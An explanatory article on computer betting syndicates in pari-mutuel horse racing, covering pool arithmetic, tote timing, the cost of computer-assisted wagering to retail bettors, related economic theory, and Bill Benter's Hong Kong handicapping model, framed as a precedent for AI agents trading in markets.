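# Computer Betting Syndicates in Horse Racing and What They Suggest about AI Agents in Markets

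## How pool betting works and where computer teams come in

Computer betting syndicates are small teams that bet on horse races using statistical models and automated software. The first worked in Hong Kong in the 1980s. Their successors now place roughly 30% of the money bet at major North American tracks, according to the trade magazine Canadian Thoroughbred. They bet into pari-mutuel pools, where customers bet against one another, so a team's winnings come from other customers and not from the racetrack. Few other markets have set ordinary people's money against software for four decades, which makes racing a useful precedent for markets where AI agents trade with people or for them. AI agents are programs, built on a general AI model, that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as buying or bargaining, with little human direction.

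### The arithmetic of a pool

Joseph Oller, a Spanish businessman, devised pari-mutuel betting in Paris in the 1860s. According to the Dublin economist Karl Whelan in *Past and Present* (2026), it appealed to bettors because the pool already held the money, while a bookmaker might not pay. The rules have hardly changed since. All bets of one type on a race go into one pot, the operator deducts a set percentage called the takeout, and the holders of winning tickets share the rest in proportion to their stakes. The takeout pays for track operations, taxes, and purses (the prize money for the races).

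Suppose customers bet $10,000 to win on a race with a takeout of 16%. The track removes $1,600, leaving $8,400. If $3,000 of the bets are on horse 5 and it wins, each dollar on it returns $8,400 ÷ $3,000 = $2.80, so a $2 ticket pays $5.60. This example comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) of seven horseplayers who are suing several track and betting companies over computer betting, but the arithmetic is standard. In general, if *V* is the whole pool, *Vᵢ* the money on horse *i* and *t* the takeout, a winning dollar returns (1 − *t*) × *V* ÷ *Vᵢ*. Tracks then round the payout down, often to the nearest ten cents.

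Number 5 has attracted 30% of the money. At a payout of $2.80 per dollar bet, a bettor needs it to win 35.7% of the time (1 ÷ 2.80) to break even. The takeout accounts for the gap between those two percentages. If every horse's share of the money matched its true chance of winning, every bet would return 84 cents on the dollar on average and nobody could come out ahead for long. To profit, a bettor has to find horses whose chances the crowd has underestimated by more than enough to cover the takeout.

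The odds on the screen are also provisional. If another $1,000 is bet on number 5 just before the start, the pool after takeout grows to $9,240, the winning tickets total $4,000, and each dollar returns $2.31 before rounding. People who bet when the screen showed $2.80 get the lower figure too, because the pool pays everyone at the final odds. Backers of the other horses gain: a horse with $1,000 on it would have paid $8.40 per dollar and now pays $9.24. When the odds move too close to the start for anyone to react, horseplayers call it a late odds change. It is their most common complaint about computer betting.

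Unlike a pool operator, a bookmaker estimates a horse's chance, builds in a margin and quotes a price. That price doesn't change once a customer has taken it, so the bookmaker carries risk. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) cites a week in October 2024 when the bookmaker BetMGM lost money on its New York customers. A pool operator cannot lose on a race in this way, since it takes its percentage whichever horse wins. Its income depends on the handle, which is the total amount bet. The handle for US racing was $769.2 million in September 2026, according to *US horse racing wagers grow by 4% in September* (Pilling, 2026).

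A bookmaker pays a skilled customer's winnings himself, whereas in a pool the other bettors pay them and the operator still collects its 16% of the skilled customer's stakes. A track therefore has a reason to welcome a heavy bettor who wins, at least until the people who lose to him stop coming.

### Many pools on one race

Win betting is the simplest case. Tracks run a separate pool for each type of bet, and the takeout varies, from 6% to 31% according to the plaintiffs' complaint. Bets on a combination of horses or races are called exotic bets. The table gives the rates that Keeneland, a Kentucky track, publishes in *Our Commitment to the Wagering Experience*. The last column shows the number of possible tickets if every race has ten runners.

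| Bet | What the bettor must pick | Takeout at Keeneland | Possible tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | The winner | 16% | 10 |
| Exacta | First two, in order | 19.5% | 90 |
| Trifecta | First three, in order | 22% | 720 |
| Superfecta | First four, in order | 22% | 5,040 |
| Daily double | Winners of two races in a row | 15% | 100 |
| Pick 5 | Winners of five races in a row | 15% | 100,000 |

A person can form an opinion about ten horses, but only a computer program can check all 5,040 superfecta prices in the minute before a race.

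### From the ticket to the pool

Until the late 1990s, Americans bet on races in cash, at the track or at a licensed off-track shop. The plaintiffs recall separate windows for each size of ticket, so a $2,000 bet meant standing in the $100 line and buying twenty tickets. Telephone accounts, and then internet accounts, ended the need to bet this way. Congress amended the federal racing statute in 2000 to cover bets that customers place across state lines by phone or "other electronic media".

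A bet now travels through the tote, the computer system that collects bets, calculates odds and closes the pools. When a customer in Ohio uses her phone to bet $5 on a race in California, her betting site passes the bet to a tote system on its side, called the guest. The guest sends the track, race, pool, horse and amount to the host, the tote system that runs the California track's pools. The host checks that betting is still open and the bet is valid, then sends back a confirmation. She has a ticket only after this confirmation. A bet made at a clerk's window at another track goes through the same steps, which the University of Arizona's *Wagering Transmission Protocol flow diagram* shows.

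The odds on screen lag behind the betting. Keeneland refreshes its odds every five seconds in the last two minutes before a race, while some of the state regulations in the University of Arizona's *Tote Odds Cycle Time* allow 60 or 90 seconds between updates. Sean Pinsonneault, a wagering consultant, told Canadian Thoroughbred that pools grow by 200–300% in the final two minutes.

Betting stops when the starting gate opens and the track's stewards send a stop command to every outlet at once, but the odds can still change after that. According to Elite Turf Club's *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), a letter to California's racing regulator, the tote company needs three to five seconds to receive the last win-pool data from guest systems around the world, then another ten to twelve to calculate and publish the odds. The final odds therefore appear about 13 to 17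 seconds after the last bet, when the horses are well into the race, and a television feed can add more delay. A bettor who sees a horse's odds drop from 6–1 to 3–1 during the race may well suspect that somebody bet after the start.

Elite takes bets from computer teams, so it has an interest in denying that suspicion. Still, Keeneland describes the same lag, and Elite says the tote company keeps time-stamped logs of every bet, which a regulator could check. Elite conceded one exception, when a steward fails to close the pools and they stay open to everybody. Old rules can lengthen the lag. In Thoroughbred Racing Commentary's *The blight of late odds shifts*, Chris Dobbins, an executive at a Jockey Club subsidiary, complained that Arizona and Florida made bets from other tracks pass through a second tote system before reaching the host. He wanted betting to close before the start for everyone.

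### What a computer team does

The racing industry calls this kind of betting computer-assisted wagering (CAW), and tracks define it by speed. The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs Aqueduct, Belmont Park and Saratoga, counts betting as CAW when it exceeds six bets per second, according to *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026). California's tracks do so when it exceeds five. A CAW team is a syndicate, or a single account holder with hired staff, that bets this way, and everyone else is a retail bettor.

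The definition is easy to enforce, but it sorts people by how fast they bet rather than how well. Elite Turf Club wrote that many prospective customers chose to stay below the threshold because CAW accounts bring background checks, a ban on cancelling bets and the cost of building software to connect to the tote. Some of these people presumably have good models, so figures for the CAW share of betting, which leave them out, probably understate how much model-driven money is in the pools.

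A team's model first estimates each horse's chance of winning, and from those chances the likelihood of each exacta, trifecta and so on. The team's software then uses live data from the pools as they fill to work out what each possible ticket would pay, and multiplies that payout by the ticket's probability. If the model gives number 5 a 38% chance of winning and the pool is paying $2.80 on a dollar bet, the bet returns $1.06 on average, so the ticket is underpriced.

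The team's own bets lower the payout. In the $10,000 pool above, betting about $280 on number 5 would lower it enough to eliminate the team's advantage. The most profitable bet is about $140, with an expected profit of a little over $4. Because the profit on each bet is so small, these teams rely on making thousands of bets, and they look beyond the win pool to find them. If the payout on number 5 is too low in the win pool, the horse may still be good value in the exacta or the daily double. Many teams also receive rebates, in which the betting outlet returns part of the takeout, so even smaller advantages are worth betting on.

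Last, the team sends its bets in batches, close to the start. By then the odds on the screen are nearer to the final ones, and nobody else has time to copy the team's bets. The team still doesn't know what others will bet in the same seconds. Elite forbids its customers to cancel, so if two teams bet on the same horse, both have to accept the lower odds.

People disagree about how much of this advantage comes from skill and how much from privilege. The plaintiffs allege that teams get dedicated fast links and priority in the processing queue. Elite Turf Club says that all customers get the same data feed and that its players' bets pass through a tote hub just as bets from ordinary betting sites do, only faster. Keeneland likewise says that teams get the same information as the public and process it more quickly. No court has ruled on this, and the defendants have asked the judge to dismiss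 the suit, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Churchill Downs, NYRA and Stronach Move to Dismiss the Horseplayers' "Rigged Pools" RICO Suit*. Neither side denies that a team can use software to read every pool and place bets at a rate no person can match. Elite said the tote company could handle up to 2,000 bets per second from a single client.

### Who else is involved

Racetracks put on the races, set the takeout and decide whose bets to accept. Tote companies, chiefly AmTote and United Tote in the United States, run the betting systems. Betting sites such as TwinSpires and NYRA Bets serve the public through online accounts, while separate platforms such as Elite serve the CAW teams. An outlet that sends money into a track's pools pays the track a host fee on each dollar. The money funds purses, so horse owners and trainers have a stake in these arrangements. Under the federal *Interstate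 Horseracing Act of 1978*, an outlet in one state may take bets on another state's races only with the consent of the host track and of the racing commissions in both states. The track generally needs a written agreement with its horsemen's group, which represents owners and trainers, before it can consent. State commissions license and supervise betting, and there is no national regulator of betting pools. Some companies hold several of these roles at once, and much of the lawsuit concerns this overlap.

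Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) called the racetrack "a natural laboratory" for the study of decisions under uncertainty. A stock has no final date, so its price today depends partly on what somebody will pay for it tomorrow, and it is hard to settle whether the price was right. A bet is settled when the race ends. Thaler and Ziemba (1988), in *Anomalies*, considered this the main advantage of betting markets for testing whether prices are rational, because researchers can compare the public odds with the results of many thousands of races. The psychologist Richard Griffith used this method in 1949, according to Whelan (2026) in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, and found that the crowd judged horses well on the whole but lost more on outsiders than on favorites. Later studies have repeatedly found this favorite-longshot bias, including one that used 5.6 million US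 records.

Odds and results do not reveal who placed the bets, and the teams are secretive, so outsiders have to draw on several sources. Theoretical models can show who should gain from skill or from waiting until the last second, given certain assumptions, but not how big the gains are in practice. A few syndicate members have published their methods and results. These accounts are the best guide to how the betting works, but only winners tend to write them. Odds data can be used to test whether late money is better informed than early money, but cannot be used to distinguish a computer team from a shrewd retail bettor. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (2025), for example, tests late money using odds at roughly five-minute intervals.

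Contracts and disclosures, like Elite's letter, contain the terms and some figures on who bets what, though the companies choose most of what they release. Betting totals track whether the public is staying or leaving, but many things besides computer teams affect them. Rule changes come closest to an experiment, because researchers can compare the pools before and after. In 2021, NYRA barred CAW play from its win pool in the last two minutes before a race, and in February 2026 it barred such play from its other pools in the last minute. Court filings can bring out facts that companies would rather keep private, but the claims in them remain one side's allegations until a judge or jury has weighed them.

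## What theory predicts when skilled bettors share a pool with the public

CAW teams win their money from the other people in the pool, and the amount follows from simple accounting. Economists have also used models of pool betting to work out what limits skilled bettors' profits, why they bet so late, and how the public is likely to respond.

### The cost to retail bettors

Call the takeout *t*, the share of the pool that CAW teams bet *s*, and the teams' return rate *w*. The return rate is the money they collect on winning tickets divided by the money they bet, before rebates. Out of every dollar in the pool, the track pays back 1 − *t*. The teams collect *s* × *w* of that, and retail bettors, who put in 1 − *s* of the dollar, collect what remains:

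retail return rate = ((1 − *t*) − *s* × *w*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Elite Turf Club worked through an example for California's regulator. The teams bet $20,000 of a $100,000 pool with a 20% takeout and get back 90% of their stakes, or $18,000. At the average return of 80%, they would get $16,000. The extra $2,000 comes from retail bettors, who get back $62,000 on their $80,000 in bets instead of $64,000. Their effective takeout, the share of their stakes they lose, is therefore 22.5% rather than the advertised 20%.

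The extra cost to retail bettors can also be written as *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (*w* − (1 − *t*)). The first factor, *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), is the amount the teams bet for each retail dollar. It is 25 cents when the teams have a fifth of the pool and 50 cents when they have a third, so the cost grows faster than the teams' share. The takeout is 20% throughout the table.

| Teams' share of the pool | Teams' return rate | Retail return rate | Effective retail takeout |
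|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 90% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| One third | 90% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 20% | 105% | 73.8% | 26.3% |

The first row is close to New York's position after its 2026 restrictions, when the teams' share of handle fell from about 20–22% to 12–13%, according to the racing newspaper DRF (2026). One third is slightly above Canadian Thoroughbred's figure for the major North American tracks. The last row is a bad case, not an estimate. TDN's *Update on CAW in California*, a trade-press report based on wagering records, found that some Elite customers averaged returns of more than 105% in some pools before rebates, but nobody has shown that all the teams in a pool do that well.

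A track that controls *s* and *w* in effect chooses how much its retail customers lose. Santa Anita Park, a California track with the same parent company as Elite, wants CAW betting to make up around 20% of its handle, with a return rate not much above 90%. Elite's example uses these numbers, so the track's policy amounts to accepting a retail takeout of about 22.5%.

The formula averages over everyone outside the CAW accounts, including skilled people who bet too slowly to count as CAW. Suppose a tenth of the retail money in Elite's example came from such people, and they also got back 90% of what they bet. Everyone else would then face an effective takeout of 23.9%. The formula also treats the teams' share and return rate as independent, but in practice a team that bets more lowers its own return.

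### How a team's own bet limits its profit

Suppose a win pool holds $100,000, the takeout is 16%, and $20,000 of the money is on a horse whose true chance of winning is 30%. The horse is paying $4.20 on the dollar, so a dollar bet on it returns $1.26 on average. But a team's own money lowers the payout, as it did in the earlier $10,000 pool, so the expected profit on a bet of *x* dollars is

*x* × (0.30 × 0.84 × (100,000 + *x*) ÷ (20,000 + *x*) − 1)

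| Team's bet | Payout per dollar if the horse wins | Team's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $4.04 | $212 |
| $3,200 | $3.74 | $387 |
| $5,000 | $3.53 | $292 |
| $6,950 | $3.33 | about $0 |
| $10,000 | $3.08 | −$760 |

Expected profit peaks at a bet of about $3,200. Another dollar on the horse would still return about $1.12 on average, but it would reduce the expected payout on the $3,200 already bet by more than the 12-cent gain. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs made this point about a single informed bettor in 1953. The best bet grows in proportion to the pool, so in a $1 million pool with the same odds it would be about $32,000, with an expected profit of $3,870.

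The team's $387 gain comes at the expense of retail bettors who had already backed the same underpriced horse. Together they lose about $2,780 on average, because their payout drops from $4.20 to $3.74 in the 30% of cases when it wins. Backers of the other horses, who had picked badly, gain about $1,880. Retail bettors as a whole are $899 worse off, which is the team's $387 plus the $512 the track collects in takeout on the team's bet. This loss is 0.9% of retail stakes, and the retail-cost formula gives the same figure.

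A $10,000 bet just before the start does much more damage. Someone who bet $100 on the horse when the screen showed $4.20 expects $420 if it wins but gets $308. At $3.08, the ticket returns only 92 cents on the dollar on average, so a good bet has become a losing one after it was made. The team loses too, but this can happen without any single team making a mistake. If three teams each bet $3,200 without knowing about the others, they lose about $640 between them on average.

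Elite acknowledges that late odds changes depend partly on whether several of its customers back the same horse. In a sample of Santa Anita win pools, CAW teams bet about 17% of the total money and 43% of the money that came in during the last minute. In several of those races the teams lost every bet, which raised the payouts to retail winners.

Teams that expect competition will bet less. *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) points out that pool betting has the same structure as Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. If two teams know the horse's true chance and each allows for the other's bet, each bets about $2,240 and expects to make $169. Together they make less than one team would alone. As more teams join, the total bet approaches $6,950 and the profit disappears. The competition doesn't help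 retail bettors, whose cost rises from $899 to about $1,110, all of which then goes to the track as takeout on the teams' bets.

### Why informed bettors wait

In most markets, an investor who knows that an asset is worth more than its price buys at once, before others push the price up. A betting pool doesn't reward speed in this way, because early and late bettors on the same horse receive the same final payout. An early bet also reveals that somebody likes the horse, and if the public or rival bettors follow, they lower the early bettor's payout.

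Ottaviani and Sørensen turned this intuition into a model. In it, two horses race, and some members of the public have already bet for fun. A very large number of small, rational bettors each have one dollar and a private piece of information about the race. The tote board shows the running totals after each round of betting, and nobody can cancel a bet. If early bets revealed private information, everyone who had waited could use it to back the better horse, so each early bettor would have done better to wait too. In equilibrium, the informed bettors therefore all bet in the final round, which means they lose the chance to learn from one another.

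The same paper contains a second model with the opposite result. In this one, a few large bettors have the same information, so they have nothing to hide, and they compete for a limited amount of profit. Suppose one team bets $3,200 first in the $100,000 pool. A second team with the same information then does best by betting about $1,800, and the expected profits are $186 for the first team and $105 for the second. Because moving first is an advantage, every bettor in the model, or all but one, bets at the first opportunity.

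CAW teams fit neither case neatly. They are large enough to move the odds, and each has its own private model, although these models probably use much of the same public data. Ottaviani and Sørensen left combining the two incentives to later research. They also assumed that everyone knows from the start how much the public will bet on each horse. Real teams don't know this, so they also have to wait for the odds to settle.

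The model implies that the way a track closes its pool affects when informed bettors bet. If the tote board lags behind the betting, they can bet at any time within the lag before the close, because nobody will see their bets until betting ends. If nobody knows exactly when betting will end, some will bet earlier to avoid being shut out, and their bets will give the public some information. In a laboratory experiment by Charles Plott and colleagues with an uncertain closing time, some participants still held back, gambling that the market would stay open, and not all the profitable bets were made.

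If informed bettors bet last, late changes in the odds should help predict winners. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* reports this pattern in Japanese races.

### Betting without knowing the price

A share buyer can place a limit order, an instruction to buy only at a stated price or better. Pool bettors can't set such a condition, for example that a $20 bet on number 5 stands only if it pays at least $4, so they have to guess the final odds. Keeping bets open until the last second only reduces how far ahead they have to guess.

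This restriction may account for the favorite-longshot bias, the public's heavier losses on outsiders than on favorites. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009) showed in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds* that the bias can arise even when every bettor is rational and none has a taste for risk.

A follow-up paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010), illustrates the mechanism with two horses that look equally good beforehand. Each bettor has some private information and bets one dollar on the horse it favors, and that horse wins two times out of three. Suppose eleven people bet, six on horse A and five on horse B. Five bets on each side cancel out, which leaves one extra bet on A. That bet is twice as likely if A is going to win, so A's true chance is two in three, or 67%. But A has only six elevenths of the money, or 55%, so it is underbet. The five people who backed B would want to switch if they saw the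 split, but they see it only after betting has closed.

With few bettors, the bias reverses. If only one person bets, the chosen horse has all of the money but only a 67% chance of winning. If three people bet and split two to one, the money matches the true chance exactly. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on how much information the bets contain relative to chance variation. Lotteries are the extreme case because nobody has information about the numbers. A popular combination is no more likely to be drawn than any other, but its winners split the prize more ways.

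Exotic pools fall between the two. They have so many possible tickets that chance plays a larger part. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite older studies that found a weaker bias in exactas than in win pools, and they predict a stronger bias where there are more informed bettors or a higher takeout.

Several other explanations fit the basic pattern. Bettors may overestimate small chances or enjoy long odds for their own sake, and the takeout may stop skilled bettors from fully correcting the odds. Kurihara and Tutiya (2018), in *Efficiency in Micro-Behaviors and FL Bias*, produced the bias in a simulation without private information. All their bettors shared one view of the 14 horses' chances, looked for the best value, and bet more heavily as the start approached. When every bettor bet on the single best-value horse, favorites received too little money. The bias was weakest when some bettors were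 less strict about value. The model has no takeout, and Kurihara and Tutiya could not fully explain the result.

The private-information account explains both the bias and late informed betting, while a taste for long odds explains only the bias. But different causes can produce the same final odds, so the odds alone cannot show which explanation is right. Nor does the bias prove that teams are exploiting the public's mistakes, since some of it may reflect information that came too late for anyone to use. A team that reads every pool in the last few seconds misses less of this late information than other bettors do.

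### Would other skilled bettors take the teams' place?

Elite argues in its letter that barring the teams would not return the 2.5 points to retail bettors. It predicts that the next-best bettors would win instead and that the pools would lose a great deal of money. Elite has an obvious interest in this argument, but a well-known result in economics supports part of it.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices cannot reflect everything that can be known when research costs money. If they did, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would not stay accurate. But if nobody did research, the first person to do some could make a good profit. A market can therefore settle only where prices are wrong by just enough to pay the people who correct them. The paper calls this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

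In their model, investors can pay a fixed cost to learn something about an asset's future return. The rest see only its price, which reflects just some of what the informed investors know because random changes in the asset's supply also affect it. More investors pay for the information until being informed is no better, after the cost, than being uninformed. Prices become more accurate as information becomes cheaper, and more investors become informed when the random changes in supply are larger.

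At the racetrack, people who bet for fun supply the random element, and their losses pay for the research. Skilled bettors must also cover the takeout. In the $100,000 pool, a bettor without a rebate has no reason to keep backing the 30% horse once it holds 25.2% of the money (30% × 0.84), so even unlimited competition would leave it underbet by 4.8 percentage points. A rebate lets a team push the odds closer to the horse's true chance. *Optimal Betting and Efficiency in Parimutuel Betting Markets with Information Costs* (Terrell and Farmer, 1996) applies the argument to a pool in which bettors can buy the true probabilities. In its model, the takeout explains why the odds stay inaccurate and why longshots return less, and a case study of a greyhound track was consistent with this.

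By this reasoning, Elite is right that a ban would not bring the cost to zero. If the teams left, underpriced horses would stay underpriced for longer, the remaining skilled bettors would earn more per dollar, and others would have a reason to join them. But the cost would not necessarily return to 2.5 points. If the replacements had 10% of the pool and also got back 90% of what they bet, the cost to everyone else would be 1.1 points. For the cost to reach 2.5 points with that share of the pool, they would need to get back 102.5%, compared with the 90% Elite assumes for its own customers.

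They would probably also find it hard to bet on the same scale. A slower bettor without a large rebate has fewer profitable bets over which to spread the cost of research. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, fewer people become informed when information costs more. The theory therefore suggests that a ban would shrink the transfer without ending it. How far it would shrink depends on how many capable bettors below the speed threshold are ready to step in.

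Elite's warning about smaller pools applies mainly to big bettors. A $20 bet lowers the payout on the 30% horse by less than half a cent on the dollar, whether the pool is $100,000 or a fifth smaller. But the best bet size for a skilled player shrinks along with the pool. The warning applies more to small bettors in exotic pools, where the money is spread over thousands of combinations and a small bet can change what a winning ticket pays.

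The public benefits somewhat from the teams' bets, which make the odds more accurate. In the example, the $3,200 bet raises the average return on the other horses from 73.5 to 75.9 cents on the dollar and cuts the return on the underpriced horse from $1.26 to $1.12, so a casual bettor's choice of horse matters less. The public's average return is still lower than it was without the team.

### When the public leaves

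Research is profitable only if other bettors lose, and casual bettors can stop at any time. Economists call it adverse selection when better-informed traders take the good deals and leave worse deals than they appear to be for everyone else, who then begin to withdraw.

In the 2010 model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, every bettor gets some enjoyment from betting, worth a certain number of cents per dollar staked. When the enjoyment is large compared with the takeout, everybody bets. As the takeout rises, people with no strong opinion about the race drop out first, so the remaining money is better informed. Once the takeout is at least as large as the enjoyment, nobody bets. The model assumes all bettors are equally skilled, but in a pool shared with CAW teams, a casual bettor has to compare the enjoyment with the effective takeout. Someone whose enjoyment is worth 21 cents per dollar would stay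 at an effective takeout of 20% and leave at 22.5%.

When some retail bettors leave, others can follow. If a quarter of the retail money left Elite's example pool and the teams kept betting $20,000, their share would rise from 20% to 25%. If the teams' return rate stayed at 90%, the effective takeout for the remaining retail bettors would rise to 23.3%, and a few more would leave.

Several things slow this spiral down. The most profitable bet shrinks with the pool, so the teams should cut their stakes as the public leaves. If the worst bettors leave first, the teams have fewer mistakes to profit from, and *w* falls. Pools also give casual bettors some protection that bookmakers don't. When informed bettors avoid a horse, its payout rises, so uninformed bettors who back it get more if it wins. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005) found in *Parimutuel versus Fixed-Odds Markets* that as the number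 of insiders grows, the average return on longshots rises in a pool but falls with a bookmaker. The most likely outcome in theory is a smaller market in which the remaining retail bettors enjoy the game enough to accept their losses. Bill Nader of the Thoroughbred Owners of California told the state's racing board that the teams need a strong retail market for their own business to last.

Retail bettors may also take a long time to notice the extra cost. Someone who bets $10 on each of 500 races a year, always on horses that have a one-in-five chance and return $4 per dollar bet, loses an average of $1,000 a year at a 20% takeout. The extra 2.5 points add $125. Luck alone gives the yearly result a standard deviation of about $360, so a single year's results would not reveal the difference, though a sudden drop in the odds on a winning ticket is easy to see.

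The extra cost does make a bankroll run out sooner. Horseplayers call re-betting winnings "churn." Someone who starts with $100 at a 20% takeout gets back $80 on average, bets that and gets back $64, and so on until the money is gone. The bets total $100 ÷ 0.20 = $500. The total falls to $444 at an effective takeout of 22.5% and to $400 at 25%. For someone making $10 bets, the first increase means about 44 bets instead of 50.

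Handle can rise while this happens. If the teams supply a fifth of the pool, the $444 of retail bets comes with $111 of team bets, and the total is about $556 instead of $500. The public loses $100 in both cases. If the teams profit after rebates, their profit comes out of that $100, and the racing industry keeps less than it would have from the smaller handle.

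## The Hong Kong syndicates' published method and results

Bill Benter, an American who began betting in Hong Kong in 1985, published an account of how his team estimated horses' chances better than the crowd did. He started from a statistical model that two academics had tried on 200 American races.

### The 1986 model

In *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* (1986), Ruth Bolton and Randall Chapman gave each horse a score, a weighted sum of facts about the horse and its jockey. If *zᵢ* is the score of horse *i* in a field of *n*, its estimated chance of winning is

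exp(*zᵢ*) ÷ (exp(*z₁*) + exp(*z₂*) + … + exp(*zₙ*))

Statisticians call this a multinomial logit model. If three horses score 0.92, 0.41 and 0, the exponentials are about 2.5, 1.5 and 1, so their chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. The chances in a race always add up to 100%, so a horse's estimate falls when a strong rival enters. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the results of past races as likely as possible.

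Bolton and Chapman used ten variables, including speed ratings from recent races, prize money per race, the weight carried, the starting position and the jockey's record. According to a summary of the paper by the blogger cyda (2020), the average speed rating explained the most, and weight hardly mattered once the other variables were in the model. Because two hundred races is a small sample, Bolton and Chapman also used the horses that finished second and third. With the winner removed, the other horses are in effect running a smaller race for second place, and the same formula applies.

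They then tested several betting rules on races that they had kept out of the fitting.

| Betting rule | Average return |
|---|---|
| Maximize expected profit on each race (Isaacs' rule) | −39.5% |
| Maximize the long-run growth of the bankroll | −14.1% |
| The same, with the bankroll reset to $1,000 before each race | −6.4% |
| The same, without longshots and marginal bets | Positive |

Isaacs' rule did worst because it treats the model's probabilities as exact, so small errors in them led to large bets on the wrong horses. Even with a −6.4% return, the model had some predictive value, since random bets would have lost roughly the takeout, usually 15% or more.

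The positive result is weaker evidence. Bolton and Chapman tried nine minimum values for the expected return and 26 for the horse's chance of winning, and according to cyda, the test covered 50 races. With so many cutoffs and so few races, some cutoffs would probably have shown a profit by luck. Bolton and Chapman claimed only that the strategy "appears to offer the promise" of positive returns.

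### Woods and Benter in Hong Kong

Most of what the public knows about the first syndicates comes from Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* (2018), which relies heavily on interviews with Benter. Benter met Alan Woods, an Australian former insurance actuary, in Las Vegas in 1980 and joined his team of blackjack card counters. Around 1984 a detective agency put them on a blacklist it circulated to casinos, so they needed another game. Woods knew about Hong Kong's betting pools. Benter found Bolton and Chapman's paper in a university library, then taught himself statistics and programming.

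Hong Kong suited the syndicates partly because its betting pools were large. By the 1990s its residents were betting about $10 billion a year on horses, more than the United States. *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing* (Lo and Bacon-Shone, 2008) gives an average win pool of $1.1 million there in the 1980s, against $52,000 at the Meadowlands in New Jersey. Since the best bet size grows in proportion to the pool, the same insight about a horse was worth about 20 times as much in Hong Kong.

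The records were also unusually complete. The same horses raced against one another at just two courses, Happy Valley and Sha Tin, so the local results contained nearly every runner's history. At an American track, many runners arrive from elsewhere, and a modeler has to guess how strong their past opponents were. Woods sent Benter yearbooks covering thousands of races, and two women spent nine months typing them into a database.

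Bettors in Hong Kong could not profit simply by backing favorites, so they had to know something about the horses. Lo and Bacon-Shone measured the favorite-longshot bias by raising each horse's share of the money to a power β and finding the β that best fitted the results. A β above 1 means that favorites win more often than their share of the money implies. They estimated 1.10 to 1.16 at five American tracks and 1.07 in Japan, but 1.04 at Happy Valley and 0.94 at Sha Tin in Hong Kong.

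Lo and Bacon-Shone suggest that large pools attract careful research, citing Benter's syndicate as an example. But computer betting is unlikely to be the main explanation for the lack of bias, because their data begin in 1981, before the syndicates arrived, and they also found no significant bias in Shanghai races from 1923 to 1935.

Benter flew to Hong Kong in September 1985 with three computers. By the next summer, he and Woods had lost $120,000 of their $150,000. Woods offered to put in more money for 90% of the partnership. Benter refused, and they split up. Woods hired programmers to improve Benter's code and was making money by 1988, when Benter came back with a few hundred thousand dollars to start again on his own.

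### Benter's model of the horses

Benter described his system in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (1994, reprinted 2008). He kept Bolton and Chapman's logit formula and worked mostly on the variables. In his experience, a modeler needed at least 500 to 1,000 races, with the full past record of every runner, and fitting on more than 1,000 added little accuracy. He also held back some races for testing, because a model with many variables can fit chance patterns in past data and then fail on new races.

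His variables covered a horse's recent condition, its past results, the circumstances of those results (such as the strength of the opposition, or bad luck in running), and the conditions of today's race. Distance shows how far he went beyond the 1986 model. Bolton and Chapman had a yes-or-no variable, which was "yes" if the horse had run three of its last four races at less than a mile. Benter's version took several steps:

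1. For each of the horse's past races, predict its finishing position from everything except distance.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual position. What remains is partly luck and partly, perhaps, a liking for certain distances.
3. Estimate how that remainder changes as the distance of the past race gets closer to today's.
4. Divide the estimate by its standard error, so that a horse with a long and consistent record gets a stronger rating than one with two or three suggestive races.

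The code for this one variable ran to several thousand lines. Benter chose between definitions by trial and error, keeping the one that improved the predictions most. He accepted variables even when he knew of no common-sense reason for them to work. One of the most useful was the number of races a horse had run. Other ideas failed. He once traveled to an archive in England to copy Hong Kong weather records, but they did not help at all. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that his model had about 20 inputs in 1988 and eventually more than 120.

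### Combining the model with the odds

The public's odds are a good forecast. Horses that attract 10% of the money win about 10% of the time, and the odds reflect information that no database contains, such as a stable's knowledge that a horse is unwell. Benter's model was about as accurate overall, but he could not safely bet on it alone.

A bettor backs only the horses that the model rates more highly than the public does. Some of these are good bets, but others only look good because the model leaves out something the public knows. As a group, these horses win less often than the model predicts, even if the model is right on average across all horses.

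Benter's solution was a second logit model with just two inputs, the first model's probability *fᵢ* and the public's probability *pᵢ*, which is the horse's share of the win pool. The combined probability is

*cᵢ* = *fᵢ*^α × *pᵢ*^β ÷ (the sum of the same product over all horses in the race)

Benter estimated the exponents α and β, which set the weight given to each forecast, from past races that he had not used to build the first model. Otherwise that model would have looked more accurate than it was and received too much weight. If the model added nothing to the odds, α would be close to zero and the combined probabilities would nearly match the public's.

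In the following example, the takeout is 17%, about Hong Kong's rate, and both exponents are 0.6, a value chosen for illustration.

| Horse | Model | Public | Payout per dollar | Combined | Expected return, model alone | Expected return, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | $2.37 | 44.1% | $1.19 | $1.05 |
| B | 30% | 45% | $1.84 | 37.7% | $0.55 | $0.70 |
| C | 20% | 20% | $4.15 | 18.2% | $0.83 | $0.75 |

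Horse A is still worth backing, but its apparent advantage shrinks from 19% to less than 5%. In many races the second step would eliminate it.

To judge a set of probabilities, Benter used a measure similar to the R² of ordinary regression. He added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the forecast had given to the actual winners, and called the total *L*. He then did the same for a forecast that gives every horse in a race an equal chance, which produces *L₀*. The measure is

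R² = 1 − *L* ÷ *L₀*

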